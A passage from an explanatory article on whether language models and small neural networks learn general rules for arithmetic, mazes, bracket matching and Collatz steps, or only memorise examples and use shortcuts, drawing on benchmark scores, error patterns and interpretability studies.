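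By 2026 the results had become more mixed. In Ni's tests on GSM-Symbolic, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%, or 94.3% when each problem had an extra clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7%, and 85.5% with the extra clause. An extra clause shouldn't make problems easier, so some of Claude's errors probably had a cause other than the new numbers, such as the format of its answers.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) automates the changing of numbers in word problems. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. The calculation has the same form and the numbers stay small. A language model proposes the changes, but ordinary code makes the edits and computes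 the new answer. Further checks reject any problem that still contains an old number.

They started from the 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion weights, had solved out of 2,000. Only 732 altered versions passed every check. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31 billion weights) | 81.4 | 74.2 |
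| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 94.3 | 87.8 |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS, each measured from 100%. That baseline is fair only for GPT-OSS, whose correct answers defined the set of 1,885 problems. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the originals and DeepSeek-R1 had solved 1,659, so they can't have solved more than 86% and 88% of that set. If the 732 problems are typical of the set, the real drops for these two models were at most about 12 and 7 points.

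Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably a little high. A model that solves a problem once may fail the same problem on a second try, and some flawed problems may have slipped through the automatic checks. On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, all three models scored between 96.6% and 100% after the same treatment. Changing small numbers seems to lower these models' scores on the longer GSM8K problems, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

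An altered problem can also be harder than the original. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) objects that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints. For example, if Natalia had sold 48 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, she would have sold 9.6 clips in May. Barker and colleagues guard against such results by requiring whole numbers where the story needs them.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) treats any drop in performance on altered problems as a measure of memorisation. In one problem, the model must calculate the pollution over a city 13 km long with a wind of 4 metres per second. The altered version changes these values to 10.524 km and 3.205 metres per second. A model that had memorised nothing could still do worse on the altered version because the arithmetic is harder.

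A different kind of test changes a problem's wording but keeps its numbers. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 variants of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on them. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and odd layouts. All four did badly when the text contained contradictory instructions, and they tended to calculate an answer even when the problem rested on an impossible premise.

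### Slips of arithmetic and errors of method

Suppose a model answers 35 to the altered problem about Natalia, where the right answer is 36. It may have worked out that a fifth of 30 is 6 and then added 30 and 6 wrongly, or it may have treated "a fifth as many" as five clips and added 30 and 5 correctly. Both errors give 35, so exact match can't distinguish an arithmetic slip from an error of method.

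Plain addition leaves little room for errors of method. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5:

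- Misalignment. The model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.
- A wrong carry in a borderline column. The model carries when the column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Small transformers trained only on addition have the same two difficulties. In GPT-5, the misalignment seems to come from receiving digits in groups of three. The model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

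The carrying errors looked random and independent of one another. In a sum of two random 100-digit numbers, about 19 columns add up to 9 or 10. A model that gets each of those columns wrong 1% of the time would avoid such errors in only 83% of sums.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy on each of the 100 products of two numbers from 1 to 10 would probably get at least one wrong. In the Qwen2.5 family, small models did better on products that appear in typical training text, which suggests memorisation. Larger models' mistakes were concentrated on problems with carries, and their wrong answers were more often off by a round amount such as 10 or 20, as in human long multiplication.

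Errors of method show up in a model's written reasoning. Sun and colleagues examined the wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, gave when asked for the rank of a matrix. A standard procedure for finding the rank takes many small calculations. Calculation made up about 65% of the model's text on the easiest matrices but under 40% on the hardest, where guesses about the answer took up more of the text. Its calculations were more accurate on the harder matrices, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem. The percentages are approximate because another language model sorted the text into calculations and guesses.

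GPT-5 also sometimes wrote less on harder problems. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), it solved all five trivial versions of a puzzle called Galaxies, two of five easy ones, and none at the two harder levels. It wrote about 21,000 tokens per attempt on the easy puzzles and 5,400 on the hardest. On other puzzles it wrote at length and still failed. These results are for 2025 models, and later models are much stronger.

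### Direct answers, written steps and code

The problems a model can solve depend heavily on whether it can write out its reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models must answer immediately, most solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the leading models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, fail at five-digit ones.

Ni measured what written reasoning adds. The test was *Number Cookbook*, which covers arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats, and has separate sets of shorter and longer numbers. Ni calls the shorter ones "in-domain", but that refers to the benchmark's own division, since the models' training data are unknown. The scores are exact match, in per cent:

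| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

With extended reasoning, the gap between Gemini's scores on shorter and longer numbers shrank from 29 points to less than 2. The gain on longer numbers was about 29 points for tasks that follow a procedure, such as addition, and 9 for tasks such as comparing two numbers. Extended reasoning used 21 times as many tokens and made Gemini slightly worse on shorter numbers. Gemini was the only model Ni ran at two settings, so the other two models' low scores don't show what they could do with extended reasoning.

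Running code removes most of the remaining difficulty with arithmetic, because a computer adds 100-digit numbers exactly. Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run short programs, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect at every number length. The model still made occasional mistakes, either by not using the program or by copying its output wrongly. A high score with code shows that the model chose the right calculation, but not that it can do the calculation on longer numbers without code.

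### What the models of late 2026 can do

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Models may run Python code when attempting the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, from 2025, solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems. A later model, GPT-5.4, solved 38% at least once in ten attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

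Unpublished problems can still be contaminated. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the answers to 28 of the original 48 problems, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. But access to the answers can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score of 98%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June revision that removed seven problems, which leaves about 41, so the model missed only one. Even if all seven came from the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, the model solved at least 12 of the remaining 13.

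Existing research can also make a new problem easier than its author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem where the model seems to have skipped much of the work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

Open problems avoid this difficulty because no complete solution was known that a model could remember. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. The reported results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's internal Claude models.

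Such proofs still need checking. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, notes that OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems in October, then withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, presents a newer benchmark whose problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026.

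A new proof is strong evidence that a model can go beyond its training data, but it doesn't measure how reliably the model solves a family of problems as their size grows. One correct proof settles an open problem, however many attempts came before it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters. GPT-5.5 tried each of 100 questions 20 times and solved 75 at least once, but only 52% of its attempts were right. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once, and 15% of its attempts were right.

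Models have improved since then, and GPT-6 Astra scored 91 on the same questions in September. But each of those questions, like each FrontierMath problem, comes in only one version. There seems to be no published test of how often GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals get one type of problem right as its numbers get larger or it takes more steps to solve.

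## Is success on an unseen regime evidence that the network learned the rule?

If a network trained on sums of up to ten digits gets almost every hundred-digit sum right, that is evidence that it learned the rule for addition, which works at every length. Memorised answers would not cover the longer sums, and most shortcuts that work at ten digits fail long before a hundred. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the network was to succeed without learning the rule.

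### The argument in numbers

By Bayes' theorem, we can update the odds that the network learned the rule after seeing a test result. We multiply the prior odds by the probability of that result if the network learned the rule, divided by its probability if it learned a shortcut. In an invented example, the odds for the rule before any test are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

A network that has learned the rule is certain to pass a test on a random hold-out, and one that has learned a shortcut passes with probability 0.95. A pass therefore raises the probability that the network has learned the rule only from 10% to 10.5% (odds of 1 to 8.55), because shortcuts also do well on problems like those in training.

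Next, we test the network on an unseen regime. A network that learned the rule passes with probability 0.9, since it can still make mistakes on longer problems, while one that learned a shortcut passes with probability 0.01. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the network learned the rule by 90, which raises the probability to 91%.

That result depends heavily on the 0.01, which a researcher usually has to guess. Suppose that one in nine of the shortcut networks has a wider shortcut, which works in the new regime as well. Leaving out the random hold-out, which made little difference, the calculation becomes:

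| Procedure | Probability before | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Wider shortcut | 10% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Other shortcuts | 80% | 0.01 | 4% |

The same pass now leaves the probability of the rule at 48%. More tests in the same regime would eliminate the other shortcuts but could never raise that probability above 50%, because the wider shortcut passes as often as the rule does. Likewise, a version of quus that matches addition below a million would pass any number of tests on those smaller numbers. A test in another direction could separate the rule from the wider shortcut. If the rule has a 0.9 probability of passing that test and the wider shortcut 0.01, a second pass raises the probability of the rule to 99%.

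The figure of 0.01 is also far too low for tests like the experiment with a held-out diffusion coefficient, where a network that only interpolates might pass nearly as often as one that learned the rule. A pass there would hardly change the odds that the network learned the rule.

### Same training score, different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. In training, every acceptable string had properly nested brackets, and every other string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The test used 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal counts but aren't properly nested.

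All 270 networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the kind they were trained on, but they differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as the counting rule would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule would, though only three rejected them all. Eighteen followed neither rule and accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. The rest rejected some of the test strings, but fewer than 90%.

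Those eighteen networks can't have used the first-bracket method on familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the strings it should reject and would score only about 75%. They must have used a better method there, while the first-bracket method determined their answers on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket method was left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only where it caused errors. All eighteen networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, whereas every one-layer network trained with weight decay counted brackets. So a correct account of what a network does inside its training range may be wrong outside it.

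Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's choice from its internals, using only familiar strings. In some two- and three-layer networks, an attention head separated the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other places. A single such place shows that a string isn't nested. Of the networks with this kind of head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. The head's absence was less useful for prediction, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half didn't have one.

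A simpler predictor, based on depth, width and weight decay, sometimes did better than the attention heads. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random nesting network above a random other network, where guessing gives 0.5. On networks left out of the fitting, the heads scored 0.85 and the simpler predictor scored 0.95. But when the left-out networks had a new combination of depth and weight decay, the simpler predictor scored only 0.54 and the heads scored 0.73. Inspecting the heads therefore helped most when there were no similar networks to fit the predictors to.

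The heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but they did not always cause it to. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier token, networks with one type of nesting head followed the rule less closely. Networks with another type followed it more closely, so their original attention had made them follow the rule less closely. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on the training distribution would have missed most of its effect.

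This success is modest because the researchers already knew the two candidate rules and could look for a matching pattern. They also had hundreds of networks to compare, which is rarely possible with a large model.

### Larger mazes and mazes with loops

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) studied a network that seems to have learned a shortcut of the wider kind. The network, DT-Net, came from earlier work and was trained on 50,000 mazes drawn as 9×9 pictures. Walls take up some of the squares, so each maze has only 5×5 places to stand. DT-Net applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more passes on a larger maze. With 3,000 passes, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99, which has 50×50 places to stand.

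The training mazes also all lacked loops, so there was exactly one route between any two places, and every start was at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed these two features separately. When the start could have several ways out, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and accuracy on larger mazes was similar. When they opened extra gaps in the walls, which creates loops, accuracy fell steeply and more passes didn't help.

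The wrong answers suggested that DT-Net was using a known method called dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks every place with only one way out, except the start and the finish, until no dead ends are left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in the answer, as DT-Net did. Knutson and colleagues compared the two on 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops. The outputs were identical 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes.

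DT-Net's agreement with dead-end filling on mazes without loops is weak evidence that the network learned that method, because every correct method gives the same route there. Their shared mistakes are much better evidence, since few other methods would make them. But dead-end filling can solve mazes whose start has several ways out, by blocking the false branches from their far ends, and DT-Net failed on 28% of such mazes. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network learned the method only approximately.

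No test that varied only the size could have revealed this, because dead-end filling works on loopless mazes of every size. It is a correct rule if the task is to solve loopless mazes, but a shortcut if the task is to find the shortest route through any maze.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some with loops. Even a very small number of loops raised overall accuracy sharply. But as they added more loops, the networks got worse at mazes larger than those in training, and their answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

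### Does failure show memorisation?

A network that fails the unseen-regime test may still have learned the rule rather than only memorised its examples. With the invented numbers, the probability that it learned the rule is only about 1%, but this assumes that a network with the rule would nearly always pass. Shintani's network failed on familiar sums when they began with a zero, so the layout alone can cause a failure. If a new layout meant that even a network with the rule passed with probability 0.1, the probability of the rule after a failure would be 9.6%, almost the same as before the test.

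Even strong evidence that a network didn't learn the rule isn't evidence that it memorised, because shortcuts also fail outside their range. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found a clear case of networks that failed often without having memorised. Their task comes from the Collatz problem, in which one halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it, adds one and halves the result. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that repeating this always leads to 1.

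A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd-number rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. For 19 it goes as follows:

1. (3 × 19 + 1)/2 = 29, which is odd.
2. (3 × 29 + 1)/2 = 44, which is even, so the halving starts.
3. 44/2 = 22, which is still even.
4. 22/2 = 11, which is odd, so the step ends.

The answer is 11, after two rises and two halvings. In general, with k rises and k′ halvings, the answer for a number n is

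((3/2)ᵏ · (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For 19 this is (9/4 × 20 − 1)/4 = 44/4 = 11. The arithmetic is simple given k and k′, but these vary from number to number.

Both can be read from the end of the number in binary. The number of 1s at the end is k, and Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both values. Here are the commonest endings, with 19 in the last row:

| Binary ending | Example | Rises | Halvings | Share of odd numbers |
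|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 9, 14, 7 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1011 | 11, 17, 26, 13 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 13, 20, 10, 5 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 7, 11, 17, 26, 13 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 10011 | 19, 29, 44, 22, 11 | 2 | 2 | 6.25% |

### Right calculation, wrong loop length

Charton and Narayanan trained a separate transformer on about 300 million examples for each number base from 2 to 57. The networks received only the number and the answer, with no mention of k, k′ or binary. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32.

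Many of the scores in between were close to 37%, 55% or 71% because each network was right on nearly all numbers with certain binary endings and on under 1% of the others. The base-3 network had learned only the first row of the table, which covers 25% of odd numbers. The base-11 network had learned the first two rows, which cover 37.5%, and networks with scores near 55% had learned the first four, which cover 56.25%. The networks learned the rows in the same order whatever the base.

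The low scores therefore don't come from memorisation. There are 500 billion odd numbers up to 10¹², and 300 million training examples cover at most 0.06% of them. Yet the base-3 network was right on almost all of the 125 billion that end in 001 in binary. It had learned a formula that is correct for one odd number in four and applied it to the rest.

The wrong answers support this, because in over 90% of failures the networks made the correct calculation but with the wrong number of rises or halvings. For a number of the same class as 19, the base-11 network halved once instead of twice. For 19 itself, this would mean answering 22 instead of 11. Networks tended to use the longest run of halvings they had learned for that number of rises. In base 27, about three quarters of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two.

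None of the networks learned the whole rule, as Charton and Narayanan acknowledge. They describe the best ones as near-perfect approximations for a large class of inputs. The base-24 network never gave a right answer for a number with 11 or more rises. Only about one odd number in 1,000 has that many, but the training data still included roughly 300,000 of them.

To give the networks more practice with many rises, every number of rises from 1 to 16 was made equally common in training. The base-24 network improved from 99.7% to 100% on the ordinary test, but accuracy fell to about 1% or less in every odd base. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the odd-base networks need the usual mixture, in which short loops are much more common than long ones, before they can learn any of the classes.

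All these scores are in-distribution, because Charton and Narayanan drew the training and test numbers uniformly from the odd numbers up to 10¹². Their paper doesn't test larger numbers, so its evidence concerns how the networks calculate inside that range. Some numbers in the range need as many as 39 rises, and larger numbers can need more. A network that fails at 11 rises inside the range is unlikely to succeed at 11 rises outside it.

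### Many partial rules at once

The calculation with invented numbers assumed that a network follows either the rule or one shortcut, but a language model may combine many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method behind simple arithmetic in four open language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. The models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. All the numbers were at most 1,000, and the model reads each as a single token.

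In the later layers, individual neurons responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to two equal numbers. None of these neurons can determine the answer alone, but a few can together. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, meets all three conditions.

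Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They needed 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, to reproduce most of the model's correct behaviour, and 91% of those neurons matched a pattern on their list. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because several patterns support each answer.

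The problems the model got wrong fitted more of its patterns on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail on problems that fitted too few. The main difference was that the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong. So listing such a model's partial rules isn't enough to predict where it will fail.

A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 works for subtraction problems that were never in the training text, so this method is not memorisation. A model built from such neurons can pass a random hold-out and may pass some tests on held-out values. But the method is not an algorithm for subtraction either, because that neuron contributes nothing to an answer of 5,000, and the model can be right in one region and wrong in the next. The model's chance of passing a test on an unseen regime would depend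 on which regime the researcher chose.

The same neurons seem to work across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A small core of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the failures.

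This is good evidence that the formats share neurons. It is weaker evidence about why the first attempt failed, because the copied activity came from a run that had already produced the right answer. Every number was below 1,000, so the result does not show that the neurons work for larger numbers.

These findings may not apply to other models. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time could use a different method, closer to column addition. The models they studied are also small and several generations old, and they answered without writing out their steps.

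### What scores, errors and internals can show

Scores show where a network is right only along the dimensions that someone thought to vary. DT-Net solved mazes of every size tested perfectly until Knutson and colleagues introduced loops. Adding tests along one dimension is easy, but a smaller test along a new dimension can be more informative.

Error patterns can distinguish methods that have the same score. Two networks that each get 37% of long Collatz steps right could have memorised different examples or learned the same two classes, and we can tell which from their wrong answers. But interpreting the errors requires a candidate method to compare them with. Charton and Narayanan could recognise the pattern because the Collatz formula has two loops, and Knutson and colleagues could recognise theirs because dead-end filling was already a known method.

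Error patterns also don't show how a network computes its answers. A network given numbers in base 3 has no direct access to their binary endings, yet it groups numbers by those endings. To test whether such networks first convert numbers to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained new ones on base conversion alone. Only eight of these new networks reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases where one base was a multiple of the other. How the odd-base networks find the binary endings is still unknown.

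Looking inside a network can fill some of these gaps. It can give a warning before the network is tested outside its training range, as with the bracket networks, and it can reveal that a network uses several methods at once. But it may locate only one part of a method and leave the rest unexplained, as with the attention head that estimates an unseen modulus.

Researchers still disagree about how language models do arithmetic. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), others have proposed that the models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation, much like the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The paper concludes that a unified explanation is still missing. Accounts based on partial rules and on exact computation may both be partly right. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that the two can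 coexist in one model, and that its methods can't identify a unique algorithm.

The question is hard partly because the field has few agreed standards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the study of networks' internal mechanisms as still largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on mathematical principles. Finding neurons that match a list of patterns shows that the list is useful, but a researcher with another list might find other patterns.

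### Not memorised, right where tested, right everywhere

The claim that a network "learned the rule" can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that the network didn't just memorise its examples. Testing this doesn't always require an unseen regime. A random hold-out was enough for the Collatz networks, because the possible inputs outnumbered the training examples by more than a thousand to one.

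A stronger claim is that the network is right across the range tested. If the test problems are a random sample, the score limits how high the error rate could plausibly be. A network that is wrong 3% of the time answers 100 problems without a mistake about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score on 100 problems leaves an error rate of up to about 3% plausible. With 10,000 problems, the limit falls to 0.03%. These limits apply only to problems drawn in the same way. For example, DT-Net's perfect score on 100 mazes of size 99×99 is evidence about loopless mazes of that size that start at a dead end.

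The strongest claim is that the network is right on every input. No finite number of tests can establish this for a task with infinitely many inputs, even if the method is a program that anyone can read. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose short Python programs after it saw 100 examples of a task, and kept the program with the fewest errors on 100 others. One task was to decide whether a 100-digit number is prime. The best program scored 100% on 10,000 new numbers, while transformers trained on the same 200 examples scored under 60%.

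In one search that Singhal and colleagues recorded, the program was the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that checks whether a number is prime using one or more smaller numbers. For any fixed list of these smaller numbers, some composite numbers pass as primes. The first to pass is 2,047 (23 × 89) when the list is just 2, and 1,373,653 when it is 2 and 3. Exceptions among 100-digit numbers are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. But a mathematician can read the program and work out where it is reliable, without having to find an exception by chance.

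For a neural network, the equivalent would be a proof about its actual weights. Ito and colleagues' proof for their bracket-counting network covers only hand-picked weights, so a trained copy would need its own proof. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) offers a possible starting point by showing how to translate a small trained transformer into a program with exactly the same outputs, provided that the step that rescales the network's internal values can be treated as linear. The researchers could often recover a short, readable program from networks that generalised to longer inputs.

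A proof that the exact translation is correct would also apply to the network, under the same assumption. If the proof were about a simplified version, one would also have to prove that the simplification changed none of the answers.

No algorithm can produce such proofs for every network that corresponds to a counting program, because no algorithm can decide whether two counting programs always agree. Proofs for individual networks may still be possible, especially when the design is simple. For example, someone could check Wei's grid-multiplication network on every local case that can occur, then argue step by step that it correctly multiplies numbers of any length.

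Such a proof would still assume a computer with enough memory for the whole grid. Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary software has similar limits, since many programs only handle integers of up to 32 or 64 bits.
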